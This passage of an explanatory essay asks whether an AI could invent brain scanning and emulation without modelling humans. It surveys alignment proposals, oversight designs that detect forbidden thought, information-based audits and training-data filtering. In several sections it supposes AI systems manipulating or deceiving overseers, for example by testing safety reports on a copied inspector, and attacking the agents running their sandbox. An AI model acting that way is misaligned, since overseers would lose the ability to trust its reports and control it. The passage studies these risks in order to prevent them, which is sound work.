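# Whether an AI could develop brain scanning and emulation technology without itself modelling humans

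## Why an AI would be asked to build brain emulation without modelling people

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. The copy, called an emulation or an upload, is a computer model that reproduces the brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. No one has emulated a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe finished wiring maps of the adult fruit fly brain and larval zebrafish maps that are still being corrected. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

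Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make powerful AI systems do what their operators intend, have proposed an indirect way to achieve this. An AI highly skilled in physics, chemistry and cell biology, but with as little knowledge of human psychology as possible, would invent the technology to scan human brains and emulate them as software. The emulated people would then do the more delicate work that nobody would trust the AI to do. The proposal only makes sense if the AI can invent the technology without a human model, meaning any representation inside the AI that carries information about how people think, what they want or how they act.

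Making an emulation takes roughly six stages:

- Preserve: fix the brain chemically after death so that its fine structure stays in place.
- Scan: cut the tissue into very thin slices and image them sharply enough to show single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.
- Reconstruct: turn the images into a connectome, the map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
- Simulate: write software that computes how the modelled neurons change over time, and set its parameters to match the brain.
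- Validate: compare the result with recorded brain activity and with behaviour.
- Run: start the emulation on enough hardware, with a simulated body or some other source of input and output.

This kind of scanning destroys the brain, so any recordings of its activity must be made while the animal or person is still alive. In Zanichelli and colleagues' account, those recordings help to set the parameters that wiring alone doesn't determine, and later serve as the benchmark that the emulation must match.

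They also distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because the same internal causes are at work, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model comes from learning how a person expresses himself, whereas an emulation comes, in principle, from copying parts, which doesn't require understanding the person.

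### Running researchers faster

The proposal comes from a bleak view of how AI development goes by default. Suppose several groups will soon be able to build an AI capable of causing a catastrophe. If one careful group builds a safe AI, that alone does little to prevent a catastrophe, because a careless group can build a dangerous one a few months later. A pivotal act is an action that uses advanced AI to end the period in which anyone could cause a catastrophe with such AI.

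The term comes from Arbital, an online reference work with a large section on alignment. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the write-up to 2015 and the term's wider use to 2020 and 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly than the definition above, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, but warns against stretching it to cover anything useful. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis does not count, because the race to build dangerous AI would go on as before. The page compares that race to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Slowing the deal by one per cent changes nothing important, but shifting the remaining aces from 10 per cent red (the good ones) to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

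That page gives emulation as an example of such a shift. In the example, an AI that cannot model human minds in any great detail can still build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators instruct it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with "minimum simulation error", and it finds a way to do so without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of working time per calendar day. Arbital states that this would not by itself save the world, since the fifty would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. On the narrower definition, then, uploading is more a route to a pivotal act than the act itself. It would help by letting the researchers work much faster than everyone racing them.

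In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser called uploading a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive. Uploaded researchers would run faster, and an upload that began as a human might come with a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model does. A commenter on Critch's *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* liked uploading because it would avoid mass destruction of property. The usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could instead monitor AI projects everywhere and intervene locally.

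A standard objection, raised in the comments on *Oh, melting the GPUs would not actually be a pivotal act*, is that hardware that can run emulated humans can also run AI at least as capable, so AI beyond the human level will already exist by the time uploading works. This objection is weaker than it seems against the present proposal, which assumes such an AI from the start and depends on keeping it limited. The reply in the same discussion identifies a more serious problem, which is that a limited AI might well design the fast computers, but getting one to do neuroscience well looks more difficult. The plan also carries a risk, because a brain scan made for emulation could be used to build a dangerous AI. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe include one in which somebody uses a complete, detailed scan of a human brain to work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, then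 builds a brain-like AI with the wrong values.

### An AI barred from modelling minds

One reason for the AI to know little about people is a general preference for giving it only the capabilities it needs. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* sets out the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, that every further capability developers have to make safe adds difficulty and new points of failure. On this view, developers should aim for the fewest capabilities that will end the dangerous period, as well as doing the safety work properly. If the task is to build a scanner, an understanding of people is a natural candidate to leave out.

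Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI designed with that omission. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. The designers of a behaviorist genie prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which declined to talk about what went on inside people's heads. The AI may be superb with materials and machines, but it has only a crude picture of its operators.

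Arbital lists four dangers that such a design might avoid. One is mind crime, in which the AI models a person in such detail that the model is someone who can suffer. Another is that the AI deceives or manipulates its programmers, which it can do far better if it can predict them. A third is recursive self-improvement, since an AI that understands minds may also understand how to redesign its own. The fourth is that an AI that reasons in detail about distant, hostile superintelligences might let its conclusions about them steer what it does. An AI that understands minds less well is less able to do any of these things, so one restriction could reduce several dangers at once.

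The design comes in two versions. In one, a cleanly built AI, perhaps able to modify itself, detects when a problem is turning into one about minds and sends it to the approved models. In the other, the AI cannot improve itself, its algorithms are all known, and its makers have shaped its abilities so that it is poor at modelling people. The first version needs a reliable alarm for every attempt to model humans or the many things they have partly affected. It also needs a test that can certify that a computation is not a person, with no loopholes and without rejecting so many harmless computations that the AI can no longer think. The second version relies on human monitors, and Arbital raises the case of an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling topic every second, each of which a person must check.

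Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted the whole idea in a comment under the page. He thought it would be shocking for anyone to give up so much usefulness for safety unless coordination was extremely good and no other approach was workable. He also doubted that the restriction would make the AI much safer. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will show up in some other way.

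The first of these objections applies strongly to an AI sold as a general assistant, but less to one that a single project builds for a single job. The second is harder to answer. The best reply is that designers may get the theory of a safe AI right and still make mistakes in building it, and that some mistakes do more damage than others.

### The case against human models

That answer comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which gives six reasons for caution about AI systems that model people. It mainly discusses approaches that teach an AI to predict what humans will approve of, which made up most practical safety research at the time.

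Their leading reason is that an AI's models of humans make audits of its work less independent. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system and people who inspect the design before it is built. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good. But if it also knows what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to their judgement.

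Another worry is that an AI meant for a bounded task might, through an error in how its values were encoded, pursue an objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles, rather than tied to human preferences. In their toy example, an AI that has learnt what people want works against it because a plus or minus sign was flipped.

Modelling people would make an AI better at manipulation, such as breaking into protected systems, hiding its activity or playing on its operators' feelings, because it could infer what mistakes the operators tend to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model against them.

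If an AI has an accurate account of human values and cares about satisfying them, another party who wants something from it can threaten the things people care about most.

Modelling people risks mind crime, because a model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. It could also produce unexpected agents. Predicting a goal-directed person can turn into a search among candidate reasoners, some with goals of their own, and the AI may end up containing a subsystem that pursues those goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this risk only slightly.

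These reasons depend on different things. Compromised audits and manipulation require a psychological model that can predict what people will believe, choose, approve of or be deceived by. Threats and badly encoded values require information about what people care about, stored where a bug or a blackmailer could reach it. Mind crime and unexpected agents, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, depend more on whether the AI runs something human-like. A mind crime could therefore occur inside an AI that knew no psychology, if it ran a copied brain to test the copy. This is presumably why Arbital's example rules out whole human brains as test cases, though the page gives no reason.

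Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard the case for avoiding human models as decisive, and the first difficulty they raise is usefulness. If an AI without human models mastered theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, they could not say how anyone would get from there to a good future, since the AI would know nothing about what a good future is. Brain emulation would fill this gap because it draws on physics and biology but produces people, who have their own values.

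### "Invent some scanning tech"

Brain scanning came into this argument two years later, on 28 February 2021, when Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed before an audience whether alignment research should put more work into AI that does little human modelling. Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

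Garrabrant argued that someone might be able to build a very capable AI that only solves problems in fields like physics, that this might be safer than the alternatives, and that it might be enough to save the world. He thought it unlikely that all three were true, but likely enough to deserve attention. Shah was a little more pessimistic about each. He could accept that such an AI would be relatively safe while it was only somewhat smarter than humans. He feared a far smarter one more than the alternatives, because an AI with goals would seek resources, study the outside world to get them, and find people there. It could then learn about them quickly and turn on them.

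Garrabrant answered that nobody should run such an AI forever, and that it only had to last until something better could take over. His concrete example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent some scanning technology, and run a literal HCH.

HCH, Christiano's idea, is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each smaller question exactly as that same person would if he too had the machine. This forms a tree of copies of one person, each handing pieces of the problem to further copies below. Since nobody can copy a person, Christiano's practical proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), trains an AI to approximate what people with such helpers would answer. With working emulations and enough computing power, the tree could consist of actual copies, and the approximation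 would be unnecessary. Garrabrant regarded a literal HCH as far safer than IDA and thought only computing power and technology stood between the two, though one would have to reach that point safely.

Donald Hobson, a participant, wondered why the tree was needed, since computers that powerful could run a virtual village of safety researchers for a hundred years in five minutes of real time. That is about ten million times real time, or a thousand times the speed in Arbital's example. His suggestion returns to the plan Arbital describes.

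The weak point came up in the question period, when someone asked how to train an AI that does not model humans at all. Garrabrant answered that an AI can already learn Go by playing against itself, with no human examples, and that similar methods might extend to mathematics, or to physics inside a simulator. He said he did not know how to get from there to "reliable brain scanning technology". Hobson suggested defining the task without reference to people, as getting as much information of a certain kind as possible out of an arbitrary lump of biochemicals. Garrabrant thought that a decent physics simulation might make it possible to state some such problem precisely, much as the rules of Go do for Go, and added that it was "super hard". Hobson's phrasing also leaves open which kind of information counts. Someone has to specify that, and for a brain it means whatever makes the copy behave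 like the original.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had a more basic doubt. To him, an AI that cannot deal with people seemed uncompetitive and unable to take over the world or help much with alignment. He found brain scanning a helpful example of what such an AI might do, but said he was "not 100% convinced" and asked for another. Garrabrant had no other example that fitted real physics, so he described an imaginary world in which cracking one mathematical code unlocks unlimited computing power. People there could have the AI crack the code, then use the computing power to run HCH. He argued that if the plan makes sense in that world, the nature of intelligence does not rule it out, and whether it makes sense in ours depends on our physics and technology. This shows that the plan is coherent, but it does not give Byrnes a second real-world example. Shah, weighing whole plans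 and not only their risks, still put IDA more than two orders of magnitude ahead.

Later in the session Joe Collman, also in the audience, said that with HCH he mostly worried about approximations that nobody is sure they have got right. He began to contrast this with uploading, where he said one is sure of the process, but Garrabrant interrupted to say that uploading was only a proof of concept, and the discussion moved on.

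It is not obvious where that confidence would come from. Building a slicing machine, a microscope and a program that traces cell membranes may well require knowledge of tissue but not of what people believe or want. Yet if these tools work, they produce a more detailed human model than any that Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about. Arbital's genie is instructed to minimize the simulation error, but it is not allowed to run a whole brain to measure that error. Someone still has to check the copy against the person, and it is hard to see how they could do that without knowing how the person behaves.

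## What counts as modelling humans

Whether an AI could build emulation technology without modelling humans depends on what counts as modelling. A program that finds synapses in images of human brain tissue holds information about people but can't be used to predict what a person will say next, whereas an emulation of that person might predict it very well. Existing definitions settle only some of the cases in between. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term for models that an AI learns from what people say, do and approve of, and for models that imitate other aspects of human thinking or behaviour. Arbital's behaviorist genie is allowed some models of minds, as long as they belong to the approved class. Neither definition clearly covers a stored brain scan, for example.

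### Five things the AI might do

An AI that designs a brain scanner needs facts about human tissue, such as how thick a cell membrane is and what a synapse looks like under an electron microscope. These facts belong to a tissue model, meaning knowledge of cells, synapses and brain chemistry that does not by itself predict what a person thinks or does. The six reasons for avoiding human models barely apply to this knowledge, since it reveals nothing about what people want or approve of. Arbital's worry about self-improvement applies only if the AI goes on to reverse engineer brain circuits, working out what they compute and why instead of just copying them.

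The AI might also store a person's scan without interpreting it, as a hard disk stores a novel. It then can't use the scan to flatter an inspector, and a bug can't turn it against wishes it can't read. Mind crime does not arise either, since nothing is running. But all the reasons to avoid modelling humans may apply later, once the AI or a thief finds out how to read or run the file.

An AI needs a psychological model to predict people's thoughts and choices, and once it can predict them, compromised audits, manipulation, threats and badly encoded values can all become dangers. Whether the model also risks mind crime or unexpected agents depends on how the AI makes its predictions. A detailed simulation of someone's reasoning might create someone who can suffer, but a table of survey results does not. Psychological models also come in degrees. A commenter under the transcript that Bensinger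 edited asked about an AI with unlimited skill at physical tasks but only a five-year-old's understanding of other people, or one that understands the people of one culture well and those of another badly.

Running an emulation is a separate matter, because the AI need not understand what it runs. If it starts an emulation and never looks at the output, audits stay as independent as before and the AI gets no better at manipulation. However, mind crime becomes a direct concern, and the computation now contains an agent with its own goals by design rather than by accident.

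Finally, the AI might optimise its actions against an emulation or a psychological model, trying an action on the model and changing it until it gets the reaction it wants. It could show a copied inspector ten thousand versions of a safety report, resetting the copy each time, and send the real inspector the version that worked best. It could manipulate the inspector this way by trial and error, without any theory of psychology, and audits would then be worth very little. If the copy can suffer, each trial is also a possible mind crime. Any emulation project has to adjust the copy in some form until it matches recordings of the original. That is different from optimising against the copy, but the two can look alike from the outside, because in both cases the AI runs a model of the brain, measures the response and changes something.

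### A scale or a line

In a 2021 conversation transcribed by Bensinger, Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how to classify an AI that does some of these things and not others. Shah thought that treating this as a yes-or-no question led people to say too many wrong things. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much human modelling a system does, and claimed that a system's position depends mostly on its task and less on the source of its training feedback. On this view, an AI that does physics stays near the bottom even if people supply the feedback, and an AI that does sales or marketing ends up near the top however its makers train it.

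Garrabrant got Shah to qualify this. If the trainers reward only results, such as whether a calculation comes out right, those results may have little to do with the people who check them. If the trainers also judge the AI's reasoning steps, they rely on their own sense of good reasoning. Nobody knows how to specify that sense without including human habits, so the AI picks up those habits too. Shah said he had not appreciated this when the conversation began. He guessed that judging the steps might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up. In a sales system, he thought it would add about one per cent, because the task already involves so much human information.

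Garrabrant cared less about the amount of human information than about whether overseers who look inside an AI can tell permitted thought from forbidden thought. He could imagine researchers learning, after twenty years of hard work, to distinguish a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Forbidding all thought about humans makes the line easier to draw, because overseers only have to notice that the AI is thinking about people, not judge why. He called this his strongest reason for avoiding human models and said the 2019 essay had left it out.

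In a comment under the transcript, Shah objects that the ban rules out a good kind of oversight. When people oversee an AI's thinking, the AI is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them. This is a serious problem if the overseers' verdicts are used in training. It is a smaller one if the overseers only watch and switch the system off when they see something forbidden, which is closer to what Garrabrant had in mind. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that some pressure remains even then, because people who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system that produced them end up favouring systems whose flaws they fail to notice. The essay treats this pressure as weaker than the pressure on an AI that itself aims for approval.

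Another participant asked whether an AI should be allowed to reason about agents in general. An AI that knows its sandbox is run by agents could attack them without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans, and feared that an AI might need it to do anything very powerful. Shah would forbid it.

Brain emulation is an awkward case for both of them. If a system's task determines its place on the scale, a project with several tasks has several places. Tracing cell membranes would score close to zero, and checking whether a copy behaves like its original would score much higher. Garrabrant's line can't exclude all thought about humans, because the AI has to think about human brains. Once tissue is permitted, the line has to be drawn within neuroscience. A circuit that detects edges in the visual field is plainly tissue,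 but a circuit that makes its owner afraid of disapproval is close to psychology, and overseers may find it hard to tell when the AI has moved from one to the other. The plan therefore loses some of the clarity that was Garrabrant's reason for the ban.

### Counting bits

A measurement would help overseers place a system on the scale or on one side of the line. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests one when it explains compromised audits in terms of high mutual information between an AI's outputs and human judgement. Mutual information is the number of bits an ideal reasoner learns about one thing from knowing another. Early in the conversation, Garrabrant used the term similarly, as a rough description of what overseers might look for inside an AI. He later said that he did not mean it as the test of whether a system models humans, and that a workable test would share only some of the same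 intuition.

Donald Hobson suggested an improvement, which was to take the mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. Otherwise almost any knowledge of chemistry would count as knowledge of people, since people's behaviour depends on chemistry. Let Z be the AI's internal state, H some facts about a mind, and B the background physics and biology. Write U for uncertainty in bits, which information theorists call entropy. The conditional mutual information is then

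I(Z; H | B) = U(H | B) − U(H | B, Z).

This is how much learning the AI's state reduces uncertainty about the mind for someone who already knows the background.

As a toy example, let H be whether one particular person prefers tea or coffee. Physics and biology don't favour either answer, so U(H | B) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a segmentation network, a program that marks which parts of a microscope image belong to which cell, has learnt only from mouse brains. Its state would be the same whichever drink the person preferred, so knowing that state leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

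Next, suppose the AI holds an encrypted scan of the person's brain, complete enough to settle the preference. The file is encrypted with RSA, a scheme in which anyone may know the key that encrypts but only the owner knows the key that decrypts. An ideal reasoner could encrypt every possible scan until one matched the file, then read the preference from that scan. No uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But no real computer could finish that search, and an AI without the decryption key can do no better than guess at random.

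The mutual information also depends on details that don't affect what the AI knows. If the operators had scrambled the scan with a random key as long as the file, many different scans would fit the scrambled file equally well, so even an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it and the mutual information would drop to zero.

Mutual information can also be too low. The definition assumes an ideal reasoner who draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows, without needing time or computation, so U(H | B) is zero for any fact about human behaviour that follows from biology. An AI could spend a year deducing from evolutionary biology how people respond to flattery, and the formula would assign zero to what it learned.

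An AI could learn a lot from very little data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing AI that reached superhuman strength from the rules and a simple training procedure, without any human games. The paper points out that the standard theories of information imply AlphaZero learnt next to nothing.

Hobson thought some computable approximation of ordinary mutual information was good enough, because a lot of random noise went into human psychology. He seems to mean that nobody could deduce the results of that noise from physics, so an AI that knows them must have got them from people. This argument works well for individual quirks like the taste for tea, but less well for general traits, which an AI might work out by reasoning and which are just as useful for manipulation. Garrabrant replied that mutual information is intractable to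 compute, and agreed with another participant that it requires an underlying probability distribution. Observing one AI once is not enough to calculate it, because it depends on how the AI's state would vary if the facts about people varied.

Garrabrant wanted a concept of "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet. It would presumably measure how much one computation reveals about another to a reasoner who cannot work everything out. TsviBT had tried to define something like it five years earlier, in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (2016). The idea is to give a good predictor with limited time the result of one computation and see how much its guesses about another change.

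In TsviBT's example, two unrelated and difficult computations each output 0 or 1, and a third computes whether their outputs differ. In ordinary information theory, learning the first output gives no information about the third, because the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited time that learns the first output can use all its time on the second computation, and its confidence in the right answer might rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

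TsviBT hoped that such a measure could cap how well an AI models a chosen thing, or detect computations that closely resemble a particular person, but concluded that the idea does not work as stated. A predictor powerful enough to compute the answer has no uncertainty left, so nothing is informative to it. The more knowledge a predictor must take into account, the more time it needs, and eventually that is enough time to compute the answer. An overseer who checks whether a computation resembles a person might also have to model that person, and so commit the mind crime he was meant to prevent.

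### Information that a limited reasoner can use

A less ambitious measure already existed when Garrabrant and Shah spoke. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reasoner with a chosen set of predictors, V, which stands for the methods a real reasoner could apply. A predictor that gives probability p to the true outcome receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for an even guess and almost zero for a confident correct one. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the predictors are given the data. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

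Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, added background knowledge to the measure:

I_V(Z → H | B) = U_V(H | B) − U_V(H | B, Z).

This is the earlier formula with limited predictors in place of the ideal reasoner. Both groups were writing about machine learning, and neither applied the measure to brain scans, so using it here extends their work. The table gives the toy case in both versions for a reasoner with realistic computing power, again assuming that a complete scan settles whether the person prefers tea or coffee.

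| What the AI holds | Mutual information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network trained on mice | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Scan encrypted with RSA | 1 bit | about 0 bits |
| Readable scan, but no simulator | 1 bit | 0 to 1 bit, depending on what the AI can infer from wiring |
| Psychological guess that is right nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Faithful emulation that the AI may question | 1 bit | 1 bit |

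The usable column fits the reasons for caution much better, since an AI can only manipulate people with information it can use. The row for the readable scan matters most to the proposal. A person's preferences are encoded in the brain's wiring, but they are very hard to read from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which data can contain a lot of information about a property, but little of it is usable because the encoding is highly nonlinear.

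Xu and colleagues show that computation can increase usable information, even though the data processing inequality says that no processing of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. In their example, a class of programs that read ordinary language can do almost nothing with an RSA-encrypted message, but can predict a good deal from the decrypted text. Similarly, reconstructing and simulating a scanned brain adds no information about the person that was not already in the tissue, but it turns information that nobody could use into an emulation that will answer questions. By this measure, an AI that holds a scan and builds a working simulator has acquired a human model, even though nobody gave it any new data about people.

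The measure is also practical to estimate. Hewitt and colleagues train two small predictors, called probes, one on the background alone and one on the background plus a model's internal state, and compare how well they predict. They used this to find where language models store information about grammar. In one layer of a model called ELMo, the older method, which scores the state and the background separately and subtracts, gave 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech. The new method gave 0.20, because it doesn't penalise the layer for lacking what the words alone already supply. An auditor could test a scanning AI in the same way, by showing it scans from many people, recording its internal states, and checking whether a probe with those states predicts each person's answers to a questionnaire better than a probe without them.

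A reassuring result from such an audit would have limited value, because the auditor chooses V. Xu and colleagues tested this on systems trained to hide an attribute such as race or gender so that their decisions would be fair. On three standard datasets, the systems hid the attribute well from the kind of neural network they had trained against, but other kinds could still recover it. Garrabrant made nearly the same comparison in Bensinger's transcript, describing a credit-scoring AI whose makers check whether its last layer reveals an applicant's race and train it until it doesn't. He said he wanted something like that for thinking about humans, only much better. If an AI is more capable than its auditors, the right V is whatever the AI can compute, which the auditors don't know.

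The measure also misses general lessons. It averages over many cases, so it picks up what varies from one case to the next, such as one person's taste in drinks. A lesson like "people trust a confident speaker" is the same in every case, and the best predictor in V may have it built in. Finzi and colleagues offer a possible remedy. They look for the program that describes a body of data most briefly within a time limit, counting both the length of the program and the bits needed for whatever it fails to predict. A lesson about people then adds to the count, because it makes the program longer. Their definitions also allow the program to use a trained model without counting the model's length. In principle, one could measure how much an AI's weights would shorten a description of a large record of human behaviour. If they shorten it a lot, the AI has learnt about people, whether from data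 or by reasoning. But this is only a suggestion for a test, and choosing the time limit raises the same problem as choosing V.

### A working definition

None of these measures gives a number below which an AI is safe, but they do make it possible to state the restriction more precisely. An AI builds emulation technology without modelling humans if it meets two conditions:

- It must not hold or acquire a usable psychological model.
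- It must not run an emulation or optimise against one.

"Usable" means that the AI, with its computing power and methods, could predict what people will believe, choose, approve of or be deceived by appreciably better than it could from the background biology alone. "Appreciably" leaves some unavoidable room for judgement. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that even abstract puzzles carry a little information about their designers, and the same must be true of a request for a brain scanner. "Acquire" covers an AI that starts out ignorant of people and then learns about them from its work or deduces psychology from biology. The second condition is separate because an AI can run a copied brain, or search for whatever persuades that brain, without understanding anything about people.

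The definition permits tissue models. It does not cover reasoning about agents in general, which would need a separate rule. It also permits the AI to store a scan, but only while the AI lacks either the key to the file or the means to interpret it, and an AI building a simulator is working to develop those means.

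## Whether the AI can start out without knowledge of people

Before the AI starts work on brains, its makers have to produce a system that is extremely good at physics, chemistry and cell biology but has no usable model of human psychology. They could train it only on material unrelated to people, which is the approach alignment researchers have mostly discussed. Or they could train it on ordinary human writing with the parts about people removed, which is closer to what experimenters have tried.

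### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave the name STEM AI to a system that learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers use transparency tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a model) to check that it isn't thinking about anything outside these subjects, which he calls its sandbox. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, he hopes such an AI would be much worse at tricking people.

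He doesn't claim that the design is safe in itself. Like Shah, he expects the best possible solver of technical problems to be dangerous, because its goals would bring it into conflict with people. He hopes that real training will stop short of that, at an AI that considers nothing outside its sandbox and so can't plan against people.

Hubinger points out a gap in this argument, since an AI could think only about permitted subjects and still create another model that thinks about forbidden ones. He suggests that developers could either try to prevent any process inside the AI from searching for ways to reach a goal, or allow such processes but make sure that each one evaluates its output by a fixed standard that doesn't include later consequences. He thinks either approach might be easier in an AI without human models, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

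Brain emulation makes this gap much harder to close, because the AI is meant to help create an emulation, which is a model that thinks about things outside the sandbox. In a protein-folding system, producing such a model would be a malfunction.

Hubinger also asks whether a STEM AI could compete. In 2020 he left open whether a leading team could train its AI this way without losing its lead, noting progress in theorem proving and protein folding. He thought the biggest obstacle might be that the finished system couldn't do most of the jobs people want advanced AI for. However, nanotechnology or cures for major diseases might be worth more than all of those jobs, and might give the AI's owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

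Of the eleven proposals Hubinger assesses, STEM AI is the only one that can't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, including how to align AI with them. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Only at the end of his assessment does he mention whole brain emulation, as one of the applications that a STEM AI might concentrate on to reduce this problem. He calls it "quite unclear" how far that is possible or would help, and gives no argument that a STEM AI could develop emulation.

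### Learning to reason without people

Some technical skill clearly doesn't require knowledge of people. In the conversation that Bensinger edited, Shah thought an AI could almost certainly do superhuman scientific work without humans. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The self-taught AlphaZero is another example.

Both systems had problems with clear answers. Donald Hobson observed that a computer with unlimited power could do by brute force anything that methods like self-play can do in practice. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program could in principle try every possible game. Parts of scanner design might also have clear answers. A program can calculate whether a set of lenses will separate two points a few nanometres apart, or simulate whether a dye will stick to a membrane. Garrabrant thought that building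 a quantum computer might similarly be reducible to a series of mathematical questions. For a scanner, though, someone would still have to specify which features of the tissue are worth preserving.

Shah would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without people to learn from. Developers would need something like evolution to discover good reasoning, and he thought learning it from people was so much easier that it would usually win. He argued that each bit of information about good decision-making that developers supply makes the search faster, and human examples supply a great many bits. Garrabrant replied that developers could draw on what people think ideal decisions look like, without copying how people actually decide. He didn't think the AI would learn much about humans from this. Shah disagreed, though not confidently. He also expected developers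 to use human feedback regardless of the safety arguments, because it is much easier than writing down in code what they want.

Avoiding human examples creates its own safety risk. Garrabrant accepted that a search for reasoning from scratch might find alien methods that are hard for anyone to understand. An AI that learns to reason from people avoids some of that risk, but its overseers can no longer clearly separate its thinking about physics from its thinking about humans. Garrabrant first suggested that the STEM approach might be less risky, then withdrew the ranking and argued that researchers should study both because the dangers are so different.

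Reasoning about agents may also be unavoidable, as Garrabrant feared. An AI in charge of a long research project has to decide what to work on next and when to give up, which is a little like managing an agent. Garrabrant thought a system might direct its own mental effort without a concept of itself as an agent, and that this might be enough. But he described the question as a gap in his understanding, and said that if some parts of agency are unavoidable, many plans are doomed. The worry for emulation is that an AI with a good general theory of agents has a head start on understanding people, even if it has never read about them.

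General AI systems in 2026 have developed as Shah expected. They learn mainly by predicting human text, and a system that predicts what a person will write next benefits from anything it can learn about the writer. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such a system has a usable model of human psychology before it is given any brain scans. The networks that trace neurons through microscope images have no such model, but they are narrow tools that couldn't invent a better microscope.

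### Leaving a subject out of training

If general skill has to come from human writing, the remaining option is to edit that writing. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted language models that know little about biological weapons. They used published facts about subjects such as virology and gene editing as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of these weapons.

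They began with a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a final stage richer in specialist material. In a lighter version, a second program classified the flagged documents in the final stage by their meaning, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96 per cent. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

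The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. On questions about the missing subjects, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer on its own, and a little better when they could see all the answers side by side. That improvement may be due more to the test than to what the models knew, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-choice test.

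The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subjects. This is encouraging for an emulation project, whose AI would keep learning about other things while it worked.

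A filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models then performed well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking worked best together. But no combination worked when the experimenters both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

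### How quickly a model catches up

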